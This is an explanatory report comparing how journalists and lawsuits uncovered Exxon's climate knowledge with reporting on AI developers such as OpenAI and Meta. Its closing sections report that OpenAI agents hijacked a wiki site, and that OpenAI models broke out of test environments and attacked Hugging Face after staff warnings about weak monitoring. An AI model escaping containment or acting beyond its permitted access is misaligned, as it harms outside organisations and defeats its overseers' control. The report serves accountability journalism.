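Britain extradited Forlit to New York in April 2026. Zraick (2026), in *Suspect in Hacking of Climate Activists Is Extradited to New York*, reported that the charges, which a grand jury had approved in 2022, carry up to 45 years in prison. By mid-October, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026), Forlit had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial in the New York area, wearing an ankle monitor. The trial could reveal evidence about the client that reporters and the victims have been unable to get.

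Exxon's lawyers relied heavily on the memo, citing it against the attorneys general of New York, Massachusetts and the Virgin Islands and in the attempt to question Pawa. In the longer complaint that Caproni refused to accept, Exxon quoted a document from the same meeting, quite possibly the same memo, which included a question about which legal routes had the best prospects of "getting discovery" and "creating scandal". So the campaigners saw lawsuits partly as a way to obtain documents and embarrass the company.

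That was fair material for a news story, but it did little for Exxon's legal argument. Exxon had to show that the attorneys general were acting in bad faith, and the memo recorded what campaigners wanted. Caproni found the accusation implausible even after considering the meetings. New York lost its case in 2019 because it failed to prove fraud.

The leak probably did more harm outside the courtroom. Some activists told Reuters the hacking had disrupted preparations for lawsuits. Pawa said Exxon had used the documents to come after him "with all guns blazing" and that the counterattack nearly put him out of business.

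### Whether publicity helps the defendant

Publishing a company's internal papers can also help the company in court. The company can then argue that the plaintiff sued too late, or that people who could read the truth in a newspaper were not deceived.

Exxon raised time limits early, against the investigations themselves. It argued that New York's laws gave the state at most six years to sue, so a request for documents back to 1977 could only be harassment. But an old memo can help to prove that a recent statement was knowingly false, and Healey's demand, for example, covered a 2014 report to shareholders as well as the 1982 review. Caproni rejected the inference of harassment along with the rest of Exxon's suit.

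The argument is stronger when a plaintiff sues over the old statements. In many kinds of cases, the limitations period starts only when the victim learns of the deception or should have learned of it. Before 2015, a state could plausibly claim that it did not know what Exxon's scientists had told their managers, but it could hardly do so afterwards. Maine sued oil companies in November 2024. If a six-year limitations period had started with ICN's series, it would have ended in 2021.

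At least one court has gone further. In January 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that the state's consumer-fraud claims against Exxon and other oil companies came too late, because the public had had access to information about climate change for decades. On that reasoning, the time limit for suing began to run long before ICN's reporters started their investigation, so their work did not affect it.

New York City accused Exxon and others of misleading consumers about how green their products were, but it lost in January 2025 because of what the public already knew. The judge found that the city could not claim both that New Yorkers knew and cared that fossil fuels cause climate change and that the companies had fooled them by failing to mention it.

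Massachusetts got past the motion to dismiss, and its accusations seem less vulnerable to either defence. Investors who know that the planet is warming may still not know how much Exxon expects warming to cost its business. The state's case is weaker where it depends on the idea that Exxon knew "long before the general public", the phrase Justia's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Attorney General* uses to describe the subject of the original investigation. The scientific papers of the 1980s show that the company was not far ahead of anyone who followed the research.

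### Suncor v. Boulder

A case now before the US Supreme Court could make most of these arguments irrelevant. On 5 October 2026 the justices heard Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County, in which Exxon and Suncor are asking them to end Boulder's lawsuit before trial. The companies mainly argue that only federal law can deal with pollution that crosses state borders, so Boulder has no claim under Colorado law even if everything in its complaint is true, including what it alleges the companies knew.

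ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports that Kannon Shanmugam, arguing for the companies, warned that if Boulder wins, some 90,000 municipalities could ask juries to set national and international energy policy. Kevin Russell, for the city, replied that states have always let people sue over harm that began elsewhere. If someone in New York defames a Boulder citizen on national television, he argued, nobody thinks that only federal law can provide a remedy. The city also maintains that it wants to recover costs and is not trying to regulate anyone.

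Justice Brett Kavanaugh seemed the most sympathetic to the companies and spoke of a "wall of precedent" in their favour. Kagan compared the case with those against tobacco companies and opioid manufacturers, and said she was waiting to hear what made this one different. Chief Justice John Roberts asked both sides hard questions. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had urged the court to end the lawsuit.

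Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, which leaves eight justices. Boulder needs only four votes, because a tie would let the case continue in the Colorado courts, though it might return to the Supreme Court later. The justices could also decide that they should not review the case before trial. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the decision could settle whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. If the companies win outright, many of those plaintiffs will never reach discovery, however good their documents are. The Massachusetts case might survive even then, because it is about false statements to consumers and investors. A court could decide that federal law governs emissions without deciding that it also governs what a company says about them.

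## What compelled documents added to the 2015 reporting

In 2016 Neela Banerjee told Daley that ICN had not managed to uncover who decided that Exxon should publicly fight climate regulation, when and why they decided it, or what debate inside the company came first. Those questions are a fair test of what officials with legal power later found.

Reporters had already partly explained Exxon's motive. In the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader*, the Columbia team concluded that Exxon feared a growing public consensus would lead to expensive policies. They inferred this from archive documents and former employees' recollections, but had no document in which senior executives settled the question.

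New York, Massachusetts and a congressional committee have since forced Exxon to hand over far more documents than the reporters saw. Most are still secret, and some of the most interesting ones became public only because journalists obtained them.

### New York's case

Exxon gave New York's attorney general millions of pages. When the case went to trial in October 2019, the central question was whether Exxon had misled investors about its "proxy cost" of carbon.

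A proxy cost is a price per ton of carbon dioxide that a company adds to its calculations because it expects governments to make emissions more expensive. In an invented example, a new oil field would earn $60 million in 2040 before carbon costs and emit a million tons of carbon dioxide that year. With a proxy cost of $80 a ton, the field would lose $20 million, while at $40 a ton it would make $20 million. Investors who believe the company uses $80 will expect it to reject the field. If its planners use $40, it may build the field, and the investors will own a riskier company than they think.

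New York accused Exxon of keeping two sets of numbers like these, one public and one secret. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office similarly alleges in its complaint that Exxon told investors its proxy cost would reach $80 a ton in developed countries by 2040, but applied lower figures.

Exxon replied that the state had confused two figures. It used one to estimate how much climate policies of all kinds would reduce demand for oil and gas, and the other to estimate what a particular project would pay for its own emissions. A company can honestly use both, because a government might charge the field in the example $40 a ton while its rules on cars cut demand for oil as much as an $80 tax would.

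Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for Exxon in December 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times, he found that the state had failed to prove that Exxon misled any reasonable investor. No investor testified to having been misled, and Exxon had disclosed by 2014 that it used both figures. On the last day of the trial, the state dropped its claims that the misstatements were part of a scheme and that investors had relied on them, without explaining why. The state did not have to prove intent for its two remaining claims, which fell under a New York securities law called the Martin Act.

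Ostrager was not deciding what Exxon had known about climate change in the 1980s, and he wrote that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to it. After four years of investigation, the trial added little to that history. Lawyers use the documents that help prove their claims, and a memo from 1988 does little to prove a claim about carbon accounting. The state did get testimony under oath, which no reporter had, from Rex Tillerson, Exxon's chief executive from 2006 to 2016, who denied having led any scheme.

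### What the Wall Street Journal saw in 2023

The public learned about some of New York's other documents nearly four years later, when the Wall Street Journal published *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* by Matthews and Eaton (2023). They described summaries of the papers that Exxon's lawyers had considered the most significant, but did not explain how they had obtained the summaries.

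These documents were also selected, but probably with the opposite bias from the Texas archive. Lawyers preparing for a trial look for the documents most likely to cause trouble, so this set may well make Exxon look worse than its full files would. A summary can also leave out a caveat that appears a page after the passage it summarizes.

The oldest item is a memo by Frank Sprow, then Exxon's head of corporate research. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026) dates it to a few weeks before the United Nations vote on setting up the IPCC, which puts it in late 1988. Sprow warned colleagues that if the world agreed on the need to act against the greenhouse effect, "substantial negative impacts on Exxon could occur". He said any further greenhouse research in his division should therefore aim mainly to "protect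 the value of our resources (oil, gas, coal)" and preserve the company's business options.

The memo comes closer to answering Banerjee than anything published in 2015. It falls between Carlson's draft of August 1988, which advised the company to emphasise uncertainty, and Levine's presentation to the board in February 1989. The motive is almost exactly what the Los Angeles Times had inferred without seeing the memo.

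The Journal's report is less helpful on who made the decision. It does not name whoever approved the policy or describe any debate over it. Sprow told Matthews and Eaton that Exxon adopted his memo as policy, but the policy he described was to stop most of the company's own climate research, pay universities to do it instead, and keep corporate research to "science to support our business". That isn't an instruction to tell the public that the science was doubtful. Hoffert, a physicist who had consulted for Exxon, thought the memo also conveyed that the company was in the oil business and would not leave it. He may be right, but this is his interpretation.

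Sprow also said that he and Lee Raymond, the former chief executive, had accepted that the climate was changing but questioned how much of the change people had caused and how serious it would be. If so, Raymond's speeches in the 1990s may have been closer to his real opinion than his critics assume. Sprow was not under oath, and he was describing a former boss more than thirty years later. Exxon's own modellers also mostly attributed the warming to people. Still, his account is direct evidence of what Raymond believed, which the 2015 reporting lacked, and it partly helps Exxon.

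The other documents date from Tillerson's time as chief executive, when the gap between the company's internal and public positions had reversed. From 2006 the company publicly acknowledged that emissions posed a risk, while Tillerson privately questioned how serious it was.

In one email about a draft disclosure on carbon emissions, Tillerson's chief of staff, William Colton, told colleagues after a 2011 meeting that Tillerson wanted the words "weather extremes and storms" deleted. He said Tillerson thought even mentioning a possible link between climate change and weather might give the idea "more credibility than he would like". The email shows who wanted the words removed and why, whereas archives often keep only the finished statement.

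Tillerson told Haroon Kheshgi, Exxon's principal climate scientist, that the IPCC's worst case, more than 4°C of warming by 2100, was "not credible". In a 2012 email, Kheshgi wrote that Tillerson wanted to engage with the IPCC partly to influence it. Chris Field, a former co-chair of one of the IPCC's working groups, rejected the criticism of the scenario. But he also said that the IPCC's procedures protect it from undue influence and that the Exxon scientists he had dealt with were professional.

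The summaries also cover the board. At a 2012 meeting on climate science and policy, one director, the former Nestlé chief executive Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, said that "money and effort spent on climate change is misplaced". In April 2015, after another presentation to the directors, Tillerson called the international target of limiting warming to 2°C "something magical" and asked, "Who is to say 2.5 is not good enough". That December, Exxon publicly supported the Paris climate agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

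How much warming to accept, and at what cost, is partly a political question, so someone can doubt the target without doubting the science. But an official who heard Exxon endorse the agreement might have wanted to know what its chief executive had told the board.

Some of the other examples are weaker than Matthews and Eaton suggest. In 2008, the year Exxon announced that it would stop funding groups that questioned climate science, a manager supported working with the American Petroleum Institute on a paper. Matthews and Eaton describe the paper's subject as uncertainty in climate science, but the manager's email referred to "uncertainty in measuring GHGs" (greenhouse gases), which could be a routine technical matter. In 2012 one of Exxon's researchers asked colleagues whether any sceptical arguments were still credible, which scientists ought to ask.

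In June 2015 Tillerson asked how well scientists could measure the effects of volcanoes and forest fires on the climate, and whether these were a major source of uncertainty. He may have been looking for doubts to use, or, as an engineer, he may just have wanted to know the answers.

Darren Woods, who succeeded Tillerson, told the Journal that the material "seems bad" out of context but that the colleagues he had worked with were "people of good intent". He added, "None of these old emails and notes matter though", and pointed to the billions the company was spending on cutting emissions. Exxon did not address the reporters' detailed questions, and Tillerson declined to comment. The complaint about context is reasonable, since the reporters had only summaries. But Exxon has the full documents and could publish them, as it did with some of its older papers in 2015.

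### What Congress got

The congressional inquiry was broader than either state's. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee began it in September 2021, questioned the heads of several oil companies on 28 October, and a few days later subpoenaed Exxon, BP, Chevron, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce.

The committee started with what reporters had found. Its hearing record reprinted an ICN article, *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015), which described Exxon's dealings with George W. Bush's White House. The article quoted a letter in which MacCracken, then finishing nine years in charge of federal climate research, told Exxon's board that it was "on the wrong side of history". The letter gave an outsider's view of Exxon's conduct, and the committee could use subpoenas to ask for the company's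 own view.

The Democrats published two batches of documents in 2022, mostly about recent years. In one set of messages, Exxon asked an oil industry climate group to remove wording that might commit the company to promoting the goals of the Paris agreement. The request fits well with what Tillerson had told the board. The release also included Croasdale's complaint about his interview.

Congress added very little about the early science. When Supran testified to the Senate Budget Committee, he cited the 1982 warning of "potentially catastrophic" effects, which ICN had published seven years before the House committee released any documents.

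The companies blacked out parts of what they handed over and withheld other documents, as committee Democrats complained in 2022 and again in 2024. The Democrats could do little about it. In a lawsuit, a judge can rule on each disputed document, but a committee generally has to vote to enforce its subpoena and then ask a court or a prosecutor to act. The Democrats lost their subpoena power in the House when Republicans took control in January 2023. They still produced a joint staff report with the Democratic-led Senate Budget Committee, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, in April 2024.

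### What Massachusetts got

Massachusetts has obtained the best evidence about Exxon's advertising, but getting it took years. The Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* records the delays. Exxon moved the 2019 lawsuit to federal court, which sent it back in March 2020. After a state judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2021, Exxon appealed under a law that protects people from being sued for petitioning the government, and lost in May 2022.

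During the appeal, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office asked to question Hoffert and another witness, Dr Werthamer, immediately, warning that it might otherwise lose their evidence because of their age or health. Exxon opposed the depositions. Reporters and Congress had already heard from Hoffert, who described his work in a 2018 podcast and told a House subcommittee in 2019 that Exxon promoted positions "its own scientists knew were wrong". A deposition would have added cross-examination by Exxon's lawyers, which might have made his account more or less convincing.

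In April 2022 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2022) filed the two sides' joint draft of a protective order to cover the material they exchanged.

The judges have ruled partly for each side. In July 2024 one of them refused to make Exxon say more about oil and gas reserves that it might never be able to extract. In April 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database, the court ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to hand over a draft presentation with comments from an Exxon lawyer, as well as McKinsey's notes of interviews with Exxon lawyers about the risks the company faced. Exxon had argued that these documents were privileged, a claim a reporter would have had no way of testing, but the court decided that McKinsey had been giving business advice.

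In early 2026, Exxon asked for a protective order to limit the remaining depositions. Manganis (2026) reported in *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* that the state wanted to ask about hundreds of topics, some nearly 50 years old. The state's opposition, filed on 15 April, made public some of the evidence it had already collected, to show why it should be allowed to ask for more.

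One of the documents was the deposition of Joseph Weissman, an Exxon scientist who had worked on making fuel from algae. Exxon had advertised this research since 2009, and by 2018 was telling the public it would have the technical ability to produce 10,000 barrels a day by 2025. *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article by Regunberg and David Arkush (2026), quotes Weissman's answer when a state lawyer asked whether a press release about the fuel was misleading. "All the clauses in there are patently false," he said. "And I told them so."

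The deposition took place on 5 August 2025, almost six years after Massachusetts sued. Brulle, Franta and colleagues (2026) quote more of it in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, a Supreme Court brief supporting Boulder. Weissman called the production target "completely impossible to achieve" and said advertising it was irresponsible.

The brief also quotes a 2017 email from the Massachusetts case. In it, Tim Barckholtz, a senior scientific adviser at Exxon, objected to advertisements that called the company a leader in carbon capture, the technology for trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. He wrote that two of Exxon's main projects, LaBarge and Gorgon, had "nothing to do with the technology" needed for power plants. Both projects separate carbon dioxide from natural gas as it comes out of the ground, which is easier than capturing it from a chimney. Exxon's claim that it had captured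 more carbon dioxide than any other company could therefore have been true but still misled people about what the company could do for the climate.

These two pieces of evidence address whether anyone told the company that its claims were wrong, which Supran and Oreskes could not learn by counting advertisements. If Weissman is right, someone did, and the company went on advertising. The evidence calls for some caution because the state chose the passages to persuade a judge, and both Regunberg and Brulle and colleagues want the oil companies to lose in court. Weissman's "I told them so" is his own account, and the quoted passages do not include the reply he got. Exxon could also argue that being technically able to make a fuel is not the same as promising to sell it, though that wouldn't help much if it could not make the fuel either.

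The 1992 paper that Regunberg and Arkush feature most prominently, "Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations", also shows why such evidence needs checking. It predicts thinner ice in the Beaufort Sea, so that "offshore petroleum operations will become easier and less costly". Regunberg asks how many more reports like it the companies are "sitting on".

This one was probably never secret. In 2015 the Los Angeles Times reported that Croasdale, Imperial's ice researcher, had told academics and government researchers in 1992 that warming "can only help lower exploration and development costs" in the same sea. In May 1992 a Canadian-American symposium met in Whitehorse, Yukon. Its proceedings, *Impacts of climate change on resource management in the north*, include a paper on offshore petroleum operations, and the University of Waterloo sold the volume for 25 Canadian dollars.

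The subject, the year and the conclusion all match, so this is very likely the talk that the Times had already described. A copy from Exxon's own files might still help the state prove that the company had read it, but the talk had been reported at least eleven years earlier.

The April filing got little attention at first. Kusnetz (2026) reported its contents for ICN on 7 October, nearly six months after the state filed it, which suggests that public court documents may go unnoticed until a reporter reads them. According to the Climate Litigation Database, a judge had already ordered Exxon in May 2026 to give the District of Columbia, which has a similar lawsuit, the documents it had produced for Massachusetts.

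### Where reporters came first

Reporters had questioned the algae programme well before Weissman's deposition. The Nation's *The Big Oil Firms Are Giving Up on Researching Algae Biofuels* reported in March 2023 that Exxon had spent just over half of the $600 million it had promised in 2009. Former employees of Viridos, Exxon's research partner, recalled that the money never seemed like much but that Exxon sent large crews to film the algae ponds for its advertisements. The Guardian reported the same month that Exxon had spent nearly $175 million advertising the programme.

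The Viridos employees spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Such an agreement generally does not excuse a witness from answering in a deposition, so Weissman could say under his own name what the employees could only hint at.

On 31 March 2026, two weeks before the Massachusetts filing, the Wall Street Journal published an article based on Exxon's internal algae documents. According to Business Report's summary of the article, *ExxonMobil promoted a biofuels breakthrough despite internal doubts*, Exxon's researchers had warned in 2020 that the algae produced only a fraction of the target amount of oil outside the laboratory. The public therefore already had much of the story by the time of the filing, and the deposition added a scientist's testimony that he had objected.

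Journalists have also used methods that no court would allow. In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative site, posed as recruiters and recorded Keith McCoy, one of Exxon's senior lobbyists, on video. McCoy told them that the company had fought "aggressively" against some of the science and had used "shadow groups" to do it. Exxon's chief executive disowned the remarks. McCoy might have been trying to impress the supposed recruiters, but he probably wouldn't have said the same thing in a deposition with a lawyer beside him.

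Public records can also provide evidence without court discovery. In February 2015, months before the Exxon series began, the New York Times reported on the funding of Wei-Hock Soon, a researcher who attributed recent warming mainly to the sun. Brulle and colleagues recount that he had taken more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests and failed to disclose it in at least eleven papers. In December 2015, the Los Angeles Times found in engineering documents that oil companies had been designing for higher seas since the mid-1990s. The companies behind a North Sea gas pipeline, including Exxon, told European regulators in 1994 that they had allowed for rising water and more frequent storms. In 1996, Mobil and Imperial assumed a sea-level rise of half a metre for a gas project off Nova Scotia. Regulators had required the pipeline documents, which could be read without a lawsuit.

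### What the 2015 reporting had missed

| Matter | What journalists had by the end of 2015 | What compulsion added | When the public learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early science | Memos, briefings and forecasts, and interviews with the scientists | Very little | 2015, from the reporters |
| Decision to stress doubt | Carlson's draft, Levine's presentation and an inferred motive | Sprow's memo, which confirms the motive but concerns research | September 2023 |
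| Conduct after 2000 | Advertisements, funding and lobbying, mostly seen from outside | Tillerson's edits, and Exxon's private reservations about the Paris goals | 2022 and 2023 |
| Board discussion | Levine's text from 1989, but no record of how directors responded | Remarks from 2012 and 2015, but none from 1989 | September 2023 |
| Advertising | The advertisements, to compare with the company's research | Barckholtz's email and Weissman's testimony | April to October 2026 |
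| Other companies | Engineering plans and the work of trade associations | Documents from BP, Chevron, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute | 2022 and 2024 |

The biggest gap is still the 1990s. The compelled documents made public contain hardly anything about what Raymond and other executives were reading or saying to each other then. New York asked for records going back to 1977, so its files may include some of this material. Massachusetts wants to question Exxon's witnesses about the whole period, but as of early December 2026 the court's docket showed no ruling on whether it can.

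## What journalists have exposed about AI developers

The Exxon reporters reconstructed decisions from decades earlier. Reporters who cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually write about the past few months or years. They have no company archive to search and few retired scientists to call. They have still obtained some things the Exxon reporters never did, including an exchange in which staff warned executives of a danger and the executives replied.

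### How the reporting conditions differ

AI developers have deposited nothing comparable to Exxon's files in Texas or Imperial Oil's in Calgary. The nearest thing to a public archive is "The OpenAI Files", which two nonprofit watchdogs compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, according to Fortune (2025). It saves reporters time, but it mostly collects what others had already revealed.

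Exxon's staff wrote memos on paper, which could survive in a cupboard for thirty years. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company has kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, a site for storing code (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026).

Slack lets an employer delete messages automatically after a set period. If an AI developer sets a short period, a concern an engineer wrote this year may be gone before any historian looks for it. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant messages, but a reporter's questions don't oblige it to keep anything.

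Electronic records do help reporters in one way, because many people can see them. OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, and anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. But computer systems can also record who looked at what, while a retired chemist with a box of memos left no such record. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, and a court filing described what the engineer had looked up with an internal AI tool. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, which reduces the number of possible sources.

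The two groups of sources differ even more in what they stand to lose financially. The scientists who were ICN's sources had left Exxon long before, while many people who know an AI developer's secrets still work there or own its shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 to keep the right to criticise the company. People with jobs or shares at stake are much closer to the whistleblowers Ellsberg had in mind.

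Exxon's scientists also published so much that outsiders could compare their work with the company's advertisements. AI developers publish research too, but the most important evidence may be in unpublished test results or in a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Nobody can read weights like a memo, so finding a dangerous tendency in them would require running and testing the model, which takes expertise and a lot of computing power. A source who leaked the weights would also give the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

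A reporter can, however, test a chatbot that is already on sale, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can leave traces on other people's computers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The public learned of it from independent researchers. No outsider could have discovered Levine's presentation to Exxon's board that way.

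The last difference is how long the reporting took to appear. ICN's series came thirty-eight years after Black briefed Exxon's managers. By then the scientists could speak freely, but it was too late to change what the company did in the 1980s. Reporters covering AI developers have less material to work with, but they have a better chance of changing what the companies do.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and AI executives often state catastrophic risks openly. Unlike the Exxon reporters, journalists covering AI developers may therefore need to look for gaps between what companies say internally and publicly about specific safeguards and incidents.

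### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the papers OpenAI gave departing employees to sign included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that the ban lasted "for the rest of their lives" and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

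Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Vox then published leaked company documents. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' shares at risk. The next day, 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. OpenAI also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers.

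Piper proved that the terms existed, and the company admitted it. It is less certain that Altman knew about them. In a later court declaration, a former OpenAI researcher disputed Altman's denial, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's signatures also suggest that he knew, but chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause. The Exxon reporters had the same difficulty establishing what executives knew from Black's and Levine's presentations.

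OpenAI changed its conduct more quickly after the reporting on its exit agreements than Exxon did after anything published about it in 2015. One reason is that OpenAI could fix the problem by rewriting a contract, which costs much less than giving up oil. Another is that exit agreements are unusually easy to leak, since the company has to give them to departing employees, some of whom leave unhappy.

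### The promised computing power

On 21 May 2024, a Fortune reporter examined a public promise by OpenAI. In July 2023 the company had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and had promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which in AI mostly means time on specialised chips.

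Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team received far less than that share in the company's quarterly budgets, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more, and named Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, as the executive who delivered the refusals. By the time the article appeared, both of the team's leaders had announced that they were leaving, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

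None of the six sources gave their names, but one of the team's two leaders, Jan Leike, had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. This disagreement makes the rest of their story a little more believable, since people who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on the timing too.

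The report is weaker on whether OpenAI had actually broken its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% after ten months:

5% × 10/12 ≈ 4.2%

The company could therefore have been on schedule even if, as the sources said, the team never came close to 20%. A schedule that left most of the computing power until the end would have been even easier to meet. Kahn does not say how much the team received.

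That reading is generous to OpenAI. A company that meant to keep its promise would have had little reason to refuse the requests so regularly, and OpenAI ensured the team would never get the rest by disbanding it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so its interpretation of the 20% is missing.

The Vox story helps explain why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. They feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both, and OpenAI did not write to its former employees until two days after Kahn's article appeared. ICN could support its interviews with memos, but Kahn's readers had to rely largely on unnamed sources.

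### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the Reuters article carried by Global News.

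Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. The company had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office noted that the company had called the passage about children an error.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. An error is possible in such a long document, but either they read the passage and accepted it, or the company's review of its own safety rules was very poor. The senator also saw a contradiction between Meta's ban on children using its platforms and the examples in the document. That contradiction is close to the gap between what Exxon said internally and what it said publicly.

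The document could not show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way with real children, which would require the chat logs. But it is the best single piece of evidence in any of these cases, because readers don't have to trust an unnamed source or guess what the company intended. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) made a similar point on his blog, where he called such documents some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave and wished that developers would publish more of them.

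### Two investigations of OpenAI in 2026

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's shortened reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

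The newspaper had seen the messages, so the warning is well established. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly too strong, because the executives answered and gave a reason, although that reason may look worse than silence. It is less clear whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. The employees had warned about a general weakness, and the reporting does not show that they foresaw this particular failure.

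OpenAI's response appears in a longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its practices faster, and he didn't dispute the emails in his quoted remarks.

The New York Times also saw Slack messages in which OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, disparaged researchers from the security firm Hacktron. The researchers had told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. He had written the messages in a channel OpenAI shared with the researchers. People outside a company, who haven't signed its employment contracts, may therefore hold its messages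 too.

Reuters published the second investigation in early November, after the engineer's arrest. Its five sources said that some staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with the company's leaders and board. These staff argued that foreign governments could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came to believe that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

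That belief is an impression, and a manager who weighed the same risks might remember the meetings differently. The sources' description of how OpenAI stored its code is easier to check, and the company partly answered it. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores, and that the shared store lacks the model weights and some of the code. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

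Hacktron's work supports the staff's general complaint. One of its researchers told the New York Times that the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which suggests its managers had come to share some of the concern.

Most of these stories are about OpenAI. The company might have more to hide than its competitors, or it might have more former employees who are willing to talk. Readers can't tell which from the articles, and they shouldn't take a lack of stories about another developer as evidence that it is safer.

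### What happens to people who talk

Around the time of the New York Times report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

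Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the firings to METR or to the attack.

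In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They wrote that talk about the firings was making current employees "afraid to speak". They have an obvious interest in describing the firings that way, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so an outsider can't judge who is right. Whoever is right, the firings would probably discourage colleagues from calling a reporter.

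Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the legal research group LawAI, said existing law protects California whistleblowers from being fired only when they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. Nolan quotes him as saying it does not cover disclosures "to private third parties or the press". Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't be protected, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

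Ordinary whistleblower laws also have a gap that matters particularly for AI, because they protect only people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

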